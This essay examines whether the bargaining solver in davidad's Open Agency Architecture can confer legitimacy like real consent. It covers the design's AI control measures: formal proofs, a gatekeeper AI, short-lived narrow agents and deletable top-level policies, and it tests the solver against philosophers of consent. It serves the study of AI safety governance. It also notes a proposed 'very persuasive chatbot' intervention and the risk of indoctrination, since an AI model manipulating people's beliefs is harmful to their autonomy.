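# Can a computed bargain stand in for consent? Stakeholder bargaining in the Open Agency Architecture

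## What the Open Agency Architecture proposes and where the bargaining happens

The Open Agency Architecture is a design for a powerful but limited artificial intelligence. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, published it on 20 December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post he introduced as an early draft. The design separates modelling the world, finding out what people want, planning, and acting, which a single AI agent would otherwise do alone. Humans inspect the model and the statements of what people want before any plan goes into effect.

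Stakeholders, meaning the people, groups or institutions whose preferences enter the process separately, will want different things from such a powerful system. Between planning and acting, a component that Dalrymple calls the bargaining solver resolves this conflict. It calculates how well each candidate plan would serve each stakeholder and then selects one plan by a formula. The stakeholders supply their preferences but do not negotiate with one another at this step. This raises a question of political philosophy as much as engineering, which is whether a bargain that a program computes from people's estimated preferences can give a deployment the same legitimacy as their real agreement. Legitimacy here means the moral standing to impose a decision on people, including those who object to it.

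### A stopgap for a dangerous period

Dalrymple wants an AI system that would help to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an AI capable of catastrophe but nobody has a reliable way to make such systems safe. He would prefer to trust AI systems as virtuous moral agents, but he fears that research towards that goal will not succeed before someone builds artificial general intelligence. He therefore proposes the architecture as a plan to pursue alongside that research, a defensive system that requires less insight into human values.

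It therefore has a deliberately modest aim. Dalrymple looks for a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and sets a lower bound on the good ones, for instance that everyone keeps access to resources sufficient for at least their previous standard of living. He does not pursue coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and then act on the answer. His August 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, suggests specifying the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, to buy humanity some time. He grants that this goes around the central problem of alignment if that problem is to build a system "you'd be happy for humanity to defer to forever", so something more ambitious would have to follow.

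It is less clear how long the stopgap should run. The 2022 post suggests that the founding coalition might set a limit of some number of decades. In April 2023, Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long explanation of the plan, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. It gives a week as an example of how long the top-level system would run, and warns that relying for decades on a partial specification of what people want could be risky. The length matters for consent because people can reconsider a one-week deployment when it ends, while one lasting several decades would bind many people who were not yet born when it began.

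The plan rests on four assumptions. The first is that scientists and AI systems can together build a model of the world that is accurate enough to plan against and that humans still understand. The second is that there is a set of describable conditions that, if met, would make existential safety highly probable. The third is that computers can prove, within that model, that a trained AI meets those conditions. The fourth is that training can produce systems that perform well within a time limit without locking in their effects afterwards. Dalrymple's statement of the third assumption adds that the method must arrive soon enough that switching to it would be a strong improvement for a coalition large enough to carry it out. The plan's feasibility therefore depends on some kind of agreement, though only within a coalition and not among everyone the system affects.

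The name comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a single opaque agent that both plans and acts with an arrangement more like an organisation, in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded tasks. Dalrymple adopted this separation of roles and added the formal world model, the mathematical proofs and the bargaining.

### Policies, utilities and sets of models

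The stakeholders bargain over a policy, a rule that specifies what the AI system should do in each situation it may meet. A policy is broader than an everyday plan because it covers situations that may never arise. It may also involve chance, assigning probabilities to different actions in the same situation.

To compare policies, the solver needs utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one stakeholder, judged by that stakeholder's own preferences. Because a policy's outcome is uncertain, the solver multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get an expected utility. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives a small example. The paper is about AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them, not Dalrymple's design in particular, but the arithmetic is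 the same. In the example, three parties face three options, and each party has a minimum below which it refuses.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Option B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Option C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lottery: 25% A, 60% B, 15% C | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.32 |
| Minimum the party accepts | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each pure option falls below at least one party's minimum, but a lottery over the three meets them all. For party 1, the lottery is worth 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64, just above that party's minimum of 0.6. Such lotteries are one reason a bargaining procedure may need randomness. Dalrymple's solver has access to random numbers, which he proposes to draw from a publicly verifiable source so that nobody can rig the lottery.

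The example also shows that Pareto-optimality can do little to narrow the choice. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better for someone and worse for no one. Options A, B and C all pass this test, and so does every lottery over them. If party 1 has a weight of 2, party 2 a weight of 1 and party 3 a weight of 1.625, every option and every lottery has the same weighted total, 2.525. A lottery that helped one party and hurt none would have to raise that total, so no such lottery exists. Even option A is Pareto-optimal, although it gives party 1 everything it could hope for and leaves the other two at 0.2.

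A further rule is needed to select one feasible outcome. This rule, called the bargaining solution, is a formula usually based on what each party would get without an agreement. Different formulas favour different outcomes, and the choice between them is itself political. The 2022 post does not name any of these formulas.

Dalrymple also wants the world model to use credal sets, within a framework called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary forecast assigns one probability to each outcome, while a credal set is a collection of probability distributions that the evidence cannot narrow down. Suppose engineers cannot tell whether a new technology's chance of failure is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. A conventional analyst might average the two figures. An analyst using a credal set keeps the whole range, and a proof of safety has to hold at its worst end. Kolly and Segerie illustrate the appeal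 with financial markets, where a pricing model may work well on most days yet leave out a crash to which nobody can assign a probability.

Using a set of models has a clear safety benefit, but it makes the bargain harder to define. One policy may give a stakeholder a range of expected utilities, and Dalrymple gives no rule for turning that range into the single number a bargaining formula needs. Using each party's worst case would fit the design's cautious approach, but the worst cases for a coastal state and an oil exporter may come from different models in the set. The formula would then use a combination of results that no single model predicts.

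### From agenda to deployment

First, an agenda-setting system helps "human representatives" agree on which principles and intended outcomes are open to negotiation. Kolly and Segerie write that the same system also sets priorities for what to add to the world model next and helps stakeholders choose the large intervention meant to end the period of risk. Their examples are nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot. People therefore make important choices before any formula runs, because the solver can only trade off what they put on the agenda.

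The agenda goes to the modellers, which are AI services that turn scientific data and human ideas into a formal description of how the world behaves, at scales from chemistry to societies. Kolly and Segerie compare the result to a cross between a digital globe and a realistic video game, and they expect humans to check it line by line. A version-control system, like the software programmers use to track changes to code, records each edit to the model and which stakeholders have reviewed it. It also records where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree.

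Elicitors are AI services that help people express what they want as formal statements about possible histories of the world, using the language that the modellers have built. A typical statement might require the system not to increase anyone's probability of dying. Adversarial elicitors search for histories that satisfy every statement so far but that people would hate, which shows the stakeholders what they forgot to say. A second version-control system stores the resulting preferences and has to revise them whenever the world model changes, because a preference about ecosystems, for example, loses its meaning if the modellers redefine the term.

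Once the world model and the preferences are available, a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, trains inside the model and produces policies that do well under various weightings of the stakeholders' demands. A verified simulator tests each policy against the unfavourable developments that the model allows, and model-checking software tries to prove bounds on how often the policy would break a safety condition. AI heuristics may speed up the proof search, but the design limits their role so that a bad heuristic can waste computing time but cannot make a false proof pass.

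The bargaining solver receives the surviving policies together with the preferences. It calculates what deploying each policy would be worth to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. That one policy then goes through a review process before it is deployed.

Once in operation, the top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to narrow systems with very short time limits (about a minute in Kolly and Segerie's example). Operators can delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier steps. Kolly and Segerie present this more as a way to fix faults than as a way to deal with a system that has the wrong goals.

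### The computation and the vote

In the 2022 post, the solver computes a bargain, and stakeholders decide collectively in a separate step whether it is ready to deploy. Before they decide, a review process gives them reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority vote, "or something that a weighted majority prefers to majority vote".

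The computation and the vote differ in most ways that matter for consent. The computation uses estimated preferences to find the policy that is best for the parties jointly, whereas in the vote people actually decide whether to go ahead. If the elicitors misunderstood a stakeholder, the computation offers no remedy because the error is already in its inputs, but the stakeholder can vote against the result. However, a majority can still approve a policy over everyone else's objections.

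Whether a bargain can stand in for consent is a question about the computation. If the vote alone made a deployment legitimate, the solver would just be a way to find proposals likely to pass, and it would need no more moral authority than a civil servant who drafts a bill. The solver matters morally only if its output gives people who lose the vote, or who never had one, a reason to accept the policy. Dalrymple does not claim in the 2022 post that it does, but the design's emphasis on a fair bargain suggests that this fairness helps justify the policy.

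*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) studies how a society might derive collective consent from individual attitudes, and shows why utilities and consent are different kinds of information. In its model, each person reports a utility for every option and also which options she finds acceptable. Two people can assign exactly the same utilities, yet one might accept every option above 0.3 while the other rejects any below 0.7. A solver given only their utilities would treat them identically. The model also has society determine which options are defensible, possibly none, before anyone decides which of these to enact. Dalrymple reverses this order. A formula first selects one option, and stakeholders then vote to approve or reject it, without a range of options to consider.

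### Dalrymple's case for governance by bargain

In Kolly and Segerie's explanation, Dalrymple says the architecture offers a concrete proposal for governing a transformative deployment. It would elicit separate goals, and even separate models of the world, from multiple stakeholders, then apply a bargaining solution to the set of Pareto-optimal policies, called the Pareto frontier. His main argument is that decision-makers who might otherwise race to build AI first will find it easier to join a coalition if they can see how the coalition will govern the result, and if that result is better for everyone than the status quo. He adds that the bargain would let advocates of regulation speak of fairness and public benefit as well as safety.

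The argument depends, as Dalrymple notes, on decision-makers believing that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe. It also has a limit he does not discuss there: a government has good reason to join if the computed bargain offers it more than a race would, but that does not yet give a reason to people outside the coalition, or to citizens whose government joined without asking them. Dalrymple touches on this problem when he cautions that anyone who adopts the architecture must also settle who gets to be a stakeholder with high bargaining power. He mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates.

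Kolly and Segerie count this caveat among the plan's weaknesses, because it puts a political bargain in the place of outer alignment, the task of specifying the right goal for an AI system, as opposed to making the system pursue whatever goal it has been given. In Dalrymple's plan, stakeholders negotiate the goal, and Kolly and Segerie see no settled answer on who the stakeholders would be, who would represent them, what weight each would carry or how to measure their gains and losses. They hope that most parties would put human survival first and that adversarial testing would filter out harmful demands, but they call the robustness of the approach uncertain.

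This objection may be less damaging to the case for safety than it looks, because Dalrymple never set out to capture all of human value, and a modest goal leaves less to get wrong. It is more serious for legitimacy. Someone who had solved outer alignment could defend a deployment by arguing that its goal was the right one, whoever had agreed to it. Dalrymple has given up that defence, which leaves only the bargain to justify the policy, and it can do so only to the extent that the parties, their weights and their recorded preferences were the proper ones.

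In 2023 the bargaining mechanism was still only an outline. The 2022 post describes the solver in a single sentence. The roadmap in the 2023 explanation lists a detailed bargaining mechanism among the things needed before AI laboratories could make joint commitments. It places that stage in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028. In a later review of the explanation, one of its two authors gave the complete lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such agendas to policymakers. Even the demonstration in a simple video game that the explanation had proposed as an early project still did not exist after two years.

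### The idea inside the ARIA programme

By then Dalrymple had moved the work to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body that the British Parliament created to support unusually ambitious research. ARIA made him a programme director and backed his programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. In March 2024 he added a note to the 2022 post saying that his programme thesis had made it largely out of date, although he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

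*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses mathematical proofs to check that another AI stays within agreed limits. Dalrymple planned to demonstrate it on a smaller scale than he had first proposed, in at least one narrow domain such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The larger ambition remained as a theory of how states and companies might come to cooperate. If research showed that AI with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue systems in under fifteen years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI, it could become rational for the main players to agree to take the safer path.

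Bargaining belonged to TA1.4, Sociotechnical Integration, the part of the programme meant to develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions", and to make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. This wording keeps the 2022 division between the bargaining formula, which produces suggestions, and a separate process for making decisions. The work was necessary because, as Dalrymple notes, a recipe for AI that provably obeys its specification is itself a risk if the specification ignores some of the people it affects.

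On 15 October 2024, ARIA invited proposals through its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call, which offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, with another £1 million to follow for studies of social impact. ARIA asked which bargaining solutions or voting mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. Under a different heading, it asked how to secure societal legitimacy, mentioning representation, accountability and explanation. This separation suggests that ARIA did not expect a formula to supply legitimacy by itself. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six winning teams, including one led by the computer scientist Markus Brill on aggregating safety preferences and another led by Aviv Ovadya on deliberative specifications. Brill is also a co-author of the paper on collective consent by Dong and colleagues.

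The programme then changed course because AI advanced faster than its director, Dalrymple, had expected. In an interview of 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to appear soon without it. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, the grids and supply chains of the original thesis, and turned its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from before its launch, took over as director.

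*Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis Ammann published in May 2026, reports that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and she redirects the effort towards making society more resilient. This removes much of the reason for the original bargain, since the 2022 plan needed a coalition able to deploy one system on behalf of many parties. Bargaining is still on the research agenda, however. Ammann asks how choices about risk can be "legitimate with respect to the stakeholders they affect", and she wants both deliberative processes and quantitative bargaining solutions, including ones that work with partial or uncertain information about people's preferences. Success, in her account, would mean specifications defensibly close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Specifications could meet this standard of hypothetical agreement without anyone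 having asked those publics.

In late 2026 the programme's visible projects concern software and hardware security. ARIA has announced eight on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used code is secure. No bargaining solver of the kind Dalrymple described has governed the deployment of a transformative AI. The closest work is theory and trials on existing data. Dong and colleagues, for example, tested their rules for collective consent on five datasets from political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decision-making, but the results were not binding on anyone.

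## Actual consent, hypothetical consent and what each can justify

A policy can seem more acceptable because people would agree to it, even if nobody has. Dalrymple's bargaining solver computes what people would agree to, and Ammann hopes for specifications that affected publics would endorse on reflection. Philosophers call agreement that a person would give under stated conditions, but has not given, hypothetical consent, and distinguish it from actual consent, which a person has given. They have long argued about whether one can replace the other, mostly with states and doctors in mind.

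### What actual consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A dentist may drill a tooth with the patient's consent, but doing so without it would be assault. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes giving consent as the exercise of a normative power, an ability to change rights and duties by choosing to. If an owner complains that somebody used his car, the borrower only has to show that the owner agreed, not that lending the car was a good idea. Related acts can also create duties. A promise binds the person who makes it, and accepting an arbitrator gives the arbitrator the power to impose further duties.

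Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. The person must actually give it, and Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, holds that it cannot bind anyone if the circumstances make it unfree or uninformed. How much information consent requires is disputed. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance of a treatment's risks does not make the decision to have it less autonomous, contrary to the common view. Freedom from duress is just as hard to define when the danger comes from the situation rather than from a person making threats, as it does for parties who bargain under the threat of catastrophe.

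The person must also be able to say no and have the refusal take effect. A landlord who tells a tenant that he will demolish her building on Friday, and asks how she feels about it, has notified her without seeking her consent. For anything that continues over time, the power to refuse usually includes the power to stop, as when a patient ends a course of treatment halfway through. Contracts are the main exception, because each side gives up the power to withdraw in return for the other side's promise.

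According to the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities' *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, ordinary people regard consent as valid if the person is capable of deciding, even when the particular decision is irrational or out of character. But Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, calls consent both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, the wishes of people who have learned to want little because they could not expect much.

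Consent also covers only the person who gives it. My neighbour's agreement to surgery does not permit anyone to operate on me. Simmons applies this to governments, arguing that a government may be legitimate with respect to some of the people it rules and not others. Whether a group can consent as a whole when some members object is a separate question about voting.

### Silence, obedience and benefit

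People can consent without saying so. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they know what their silence means and could easily have spoken. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, therefore counts tacit consent as a kind of actual consent. It has to meet the same conditions as spoken consent. Hypothetical consent is different because the person has done nothing, even silently, to express agreement.

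David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) criticizes the appeal to tacit consent, which defenders of government by consent have often relied on. Hume grants that people must first have accepted authority voluntarily, because they are too nearly equal in strength for anyone to have subdued the rest alone. But he thinks this tells us little about existing governments, most of which began in conquest or usurpation. He also denies that subjects consent just by staying in a country, since a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compares this to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not leap into the sea.

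Hume adds that people born under an established government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth. He thinks it would be absurd to infer a choice from the behaviour of someone who does not believe he has one. This matters for the Open Agency Architecture because its elicitors get real answers from real people. Someone who tells an elicitor that she values clean rivers above cheap electricity may be answering freely and with good information, but she is describing her preferences. She has not agreed to a bargain computed from them, just as a patient who tells a doctor where it hurts has not agreed to an operation.

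Obedience and approval are no better as evidence of consent. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe in it. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate through indoctrination. This is a practical worry for Dalrymple's plan, since Kolly and Segerie give a very persuasive chatbot as an example of an intervention. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, gives attitudes more weight and argues that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use force against them. Even if that is right, citizens must actually hold this attitude, and a solver's estimate of how well a policy would serve them is not evidence that they do.

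Similarly, a stranger who does someone an unrequested favour does not gain the right to give her orders. Simmons allows that people who benefit substantially from a state, or deal with it in other meaningful ways, may come to have particular obligations to it. If so, those obligations arise from their actual dealings with the state, so a forecast of benefits made before deployment cannot create them.

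### The argument for substitution

Someone who wanted to argue that the solver's output can replace consent would need something like the following five premises.

1. What people would agree to under fair conditions has the moral force of an agreement they have made.
2. The solver's bargaining rule picks what the stakeholders would agree to under those conditions.
3. The disagreement point, the outcome the solver assumes for each stakeholder if there is no deal, is a fair fallback.
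4. Everyone whose agreement matters is a stakeholder or has a proper representative.
5. The stakeholders' preferences are as the solver estimates them.

If all five premises are true, the selected policy has the legitimacy that real agreement would give it, but the argument fails if any of them is false. For example, if premise 4 is false because the coalition left out a country, the bargain might have the force of an agreement for the participants but not for that country's citizens. The deployment would not necessarily be wrong if the argument failed, since something other than consent might justify it.

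Premises 2 to 5 concern the solver's design and the quality of its inputs. Premise 1 is a claim about consent, and the clearest way to test it is to assume the others are true. Suppose that every time the solver's stakeholders have later negotiated under fair conditions, they have arrived at the policy it had already selected. The question is whether its next selection would bind people who have not negotiated at all.

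Three cases help to answer it:

- **The patient.** A surgeon receives an unconscious woman who will die without an operation. She would agree to it if she were awake.
- **The painting.** An owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and on Wednesday a buyer demands it at Monday's price.
- **The refuser.** A woman is present, understands a proposal and says no. An accurate model of her predicts that she would say yes under fair conditions.

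### Dworkin's objection

The best-known attack on premise 1 began as a criticism of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, wealth or tastes. He argues that in this "original position" they would choose extensive equal liberties and would permit inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off. Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), assumes for the sake of argument that they would, then asks why their choice should matter to people who never made it. When someone signs an actual contract, his signature is in itself a strong reason to hold him to the terms, even if he misjudged his interests, but a hypothetical contract, Dworkin writes, is "no contract at all".

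Dworkin illustrates the point with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, the players discover that the deck is one card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but another refuses because he knows he is about to win. If asked before the game, he would probably have agreed to abandon any hand played with a short deck. For Dworkin, that shows only that the rule is so obviously fair that nobody without an immediate stake would reject it. The rule's fairness is the reason to abandon the hand, and his hypothetical agreement adds no further reason.

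In a variation on the story, the player would have accepted the rule only because he was desperate to play. It is still true that he would have agreed, but this no longer suggests that the rule is fair. He can reply that he is lucky nobody raised the matter. Yet Dworkin says that if someone had raised it and he had given in, the agreement would have bound him and he could not have complained of duress.

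This difference creates a serious problem for a bargaining solver. Bargaining formulas usually start from the disagreement point, so a party that badly needs a deal may get worse terms. The result is therefore partly a prediction of who would give in. People who give in during a real negotiation bind themselves by doing so, but nobody has actually made a predicted concession, and the fact that a weak party would have made it is hardly a reason to hold that party to it.

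Dworkin does accept a role for hypothetical consent in medicine. If a doctor gives an unconscious man a blood transfusion, it matters that he would have agreed to it at the time and in those circumstances, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The same applies to the patient above. Dworkin's own example of the painting is different because the owner would have sold it on Monday, when he did not know its value, but not afterwards. He may have been lucky that nobody made the offer on Monday, but that does not justify a court in forcing the sale later.

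A stakeholder could easily be in that owner's position. The solver works from preferences she recorded before the bargain existed, and she learns what the bargain gives her and everyone else only after the solver has finished. She may still be content with it, but her earlier answers do not show whether she is.

### Simmons on the good that nobody agreed to

A defender of premise 1 could accept all this and reply that if a policy is good for everyone and treats them fairly, it may hardly matter whether we describe it as one they would accept. Simmons rejects this reply by distinguishing a state's justification from its legitimacy. To justify a state is to show that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A state's legitimacy is its right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. That right depends on what has happened between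 the state and each of those people, above all on whether they consented.

He compares states with businesses. A company may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its customers very well, but that does not entitle it to bill someone who never became a customer. Similarly, if the buyer offered twice what the painting is worth, the sale would be an excellent bargain for the owner, but he would still be free to keep his painting. On this view, the refuser may be foolish to turn the policy down, but she has the right to do so however good the offer is.

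The main opposition comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people cannot have secure rights outside a state and therefore have a duty to enter one. He held that anyone who stays outside threatens the security of the rest. Simmons replies that a single outsider who respects other people's rights is a minor threat to a secure society. He adds that a duty to join some state does not imply a duty to obey the particular state one lives in.

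Kant's argument looks stronger when the outsider is building an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Simmons could treat this as more than non-participation, because he allows states to resist active attempts to undermine them. That might justify stopping a dangerous project, but imposing a policy that governs everyone's affairs for years, including those of people who threaten nobody, needs further justification.

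Defenders of the solver could also claim a weaker kind of legitimacy. Simmons notes that some theorists understand legitimacy as a mere liberty to use force, with no corresponding duty on anyone to obey. On this view, a justified deployment might be permissible even if the people it affects owe it no cooperation. That may be enough for a system that acts directly and gives few orders. But defenders would have to give up the claim that the bargain works like an agreement, since an agreement would have created duties on both sides.

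### Rawls and Stark on what hypothetical agreement is for

Rawls knew that nobody has ever been in the original position. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, he says that its conditions matter because they are "ones that we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept. For instance, we already think that a person's wealth should not help her write rules that favour the wealthy. We apply that belief when we imagine her choosing rules without knowing whether she is wealthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the moral content of the argument lies in the constraints on the choosers. The hypothetical agreement shows what follows from those constraints when we apply them together.

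This gives Rawls an answer to the case of the painting. The owner's ignorance on Monday was an accident that a fair sale does not require, whereas ignorance of one's own wealth and talents is meant to rule out bias. Dworkin is not satisfied, because that ignorance also changes what it is rational to want. People who know their talents might prefer riskier principles that are not obviously unfair, so Rawls still has to explain why the cautious choice of people who know less should govern them.

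Rawls's defence supports the solver less well than it supports his own theory, because the solver's stakeholders are not behind a veil of ignorance. The solver works from their actual preferences, including those that come from being rich or well armed. Stark distinguishes between contract theories that build moral requirements into the imagined choice and those, like Thomas Hobbes's, that assume only rational and informed choosers. A solver that only combines existing preferences is closer to Hobbes's theory. Its designers could add fairness through the fallback, the weights and the agenda, but the case for its output would then rest on those decisions.

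Stark nevertheless thinks that critics have dismissed hypothetical consent too quickly. On her reading of Rawls, principles are just because idealised people would choose them, so the agreement is an essential part of the justification and not only a vivid way of describing principles that are just for some other reason. Hypothetical consent can show which principles should structure our institutions and give people a reason to follow them voluntarily.

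Stark argues that hypothetical agreement to principles doesn't justify forcing people to follow them: "Only actual consent sanctions coercion." Suppose someone weeds my garden without asking and then demands $25 because I would have agreed to pay that much. Even if I would have agreed, Stark says, he has no right to the money. Theorists who rely on hypothetical agreement therefore need a separate argument for enforcement. Rawls appeals to a natural duty to support just institutions, and others appeal to fair play or gratitude.

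Stark says that hypothetical consent can make principles legitimate, but by "legitimate" she means only "justified", so her claim doesn't support premise 1. She denies that hypothetical consent supplies legitimacy in the sense of standing to impose a decision on people who object. In her example, a woman may have every reason to undergo an operation, but if she undergoes it against her will, she has not done so voluntarily. Similarly, the solver might give the refuser a good reason to change her mind, but it would not make her a willing participant if she still refused.

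### Estlund on refusals that do not count

David Estlund's idea of normative consent offers a way to override the refuser. *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* presents it as a new theory of authority, meaning the power to give people orders that they have a duty to follow. Everyone accepts that consent is sometimes null, as when a kidnapper forces a victim to sign a contract. Estlund proposes that a refusal can also be null if it was wrong to refuse. According to *Normative consent and authority*, the person who refused then comes under the authority just as if she had consented.

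Suppose a lifeguard organising a rescue asks a strong swimmer on the beach to follow her instructions, and he refuses because he does not want to get his hair wet. Many people would say that he ought to have agreed, and that he cannot escape her authority by wrongly refusing it. By the same reasoning, people who were never asked may be under an authority without having done anything, if it would have been wrong for them to refuse.

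Normative consent hardly applies to the patient or the painting, because people are usually entitled to refuse an operation, even a wise one, and the owner has no duty to sell. The important case is the refuser, and it depends on whether she has a duty to agree. Suppose she does have a duty to accept some arrangement that prevents a catastrophe. Many different policies might do that, each dividing the benefits differently, and all of them may be Pareto-optimal. Her duty to accept some such policy would not oblige her to accept the particular one that the solver selected. A defender would have to show why she is specially obliged to accept the result of this procedure, which is much of what premise 1 was supposed to establish.

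It is also unclear how much a person forfeits by wrongly refusing consent. A man who promised his family that he would have an operation may do wrong by backing out, but the surgeon still may not operate on him. Even if the swimmer has to obey the lifeguard, it does not follow that she may do whatever she likes to him. A deployed AI system would often act directly on people's surroundings and resources, so the surgeon is the closer comparison. Edmundson (2011) doubts that the theory works even for political authority, because it preserves too little of what makes actual consent valuable.

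### Enoch and the two sides of autonomy

Enoch sets out a tempting argument that hypothetical consent never matters and only the reasons behind it do. The operation is permissible because the patient would consent, and she would consent because she wants to live and cares about her family. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third. On this argument, the operation is permissible because she wants to live and cares about her family, and her hypothetical consent plays no part in justifying it.

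Enoch accepts every step except the last. He points out that different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but to explain its effect on an organism, we may only need to know that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might agree out of fear of death, a sense of duty or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. The surgeon only needs to know that she would agree, not why.

This reply works best when the imagined change is small, as in "if she were conscious" or "if she knew the bridge was unsafe". It works less well for "if she were rational", because we may be counting as rational only the reasons we think she ought to have. Premise 1 relies on "fair conditions", which raises the same difficulty. Hypothetical agreement is weaker evidence of people's own will the more we have to change about them to get it.

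To show when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious objection. The other is terrified of needles and regards his fear as a nuisance he would like to be rid of. Giving the transfusion seems much more troubling in the first case, even if both patients would object equally strongly. Enoch thinks this is because it would attack something central to who the Christian Scientist is, while the other patient's fear is not central to who he is.

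Enoch calls the value at stake non-alienation, which means living in accordance with one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can protect it, because we can ask what someone would accept given the commitments she identifies with. This is the strongest of the defences of a computed bargain discussed here, but a utility number may show only how strongly each patient objects, not whether the objection comes from a deep commitment. An elicitor could also ask people which of their wishes they endorse, though Enoch warns that we may not want a state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

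Autonomy also includes what Enoch calls sovereignty, the right to have the last word on certain matters. Suppose his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Nobody's deepest commitments depend on the salt, but once he has heard her concerns and insisted, the decision is his. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would have chosen differently under other conditions. Hypothetical consent cannot protect sovereignty, because sovereignty is about who actually decides.

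The distinction accounts for all three cases. The unconscious patient cannot exercise her sovereignty, so the surgeon does her best by following the patient's commitments. The owner of the painting and the refuser can decide for themselves, and have done so. Enoch thinks politics is largely about sovereignty too. A dictator who governed in perfect harmony with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictator, because the people would have no say. He concludes that theories which base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

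Enoch's view still gives the solver's result some support. He accepts that a political arrangement is better if it fits people's deep commitments, and he thinks hypothetical consent can make a wrong less serious without making it right. A policy that stakeholders would accept is therefore preferable to one they would hate. But Premise 1 is much stronger, because it gives their hypothetical acceptance the same force as a real agreement.

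### When it is possible to ask

The surgeon relies on a prediction because she cannot wake her patient. If the patient were alert in the next room, the same prediction would not justify operating without asking. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. You are right that he would agree, but taking the book denies him the chance to decide. Dworkin's remark that the unconscious man "lost nothing by not being consulted" therefore cannot apply to people who are awake.

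Urgency can excuse acting without consent, but only for a while. In another of Enoch's examples, a traveller is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and the only person who knows it is unstable doesn't speak his language. That person may hold him back until an interpreter arrives. Once the interpreter has explained the danger, the traveller can speak for himself, and his rescuer can no longer rely on a guess about what he would say. Urgency could similarly excuse the first days of an AI deployment that began in an emergency. The excuse would be much weaker after several years in which the people affected could have given an answer.

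In the Open Agency Architecture, failing to ask stakeholders whether they agree is especially hard to excuse, because the organisers already contact them to elicit their preferences. The organisers can't ask about the policy at that stage, since the solver has not yet chosen it, but they could return to stakeholders with the result. The vote in Dalrymple's review process does this for those who take part. If a voter says yes, nobody needs to predict her agreement, and if she says no, her answer prevails over the prediction on Enoch's account of sovereignty. The prediction can therefore make a difference only for people who do not vote.

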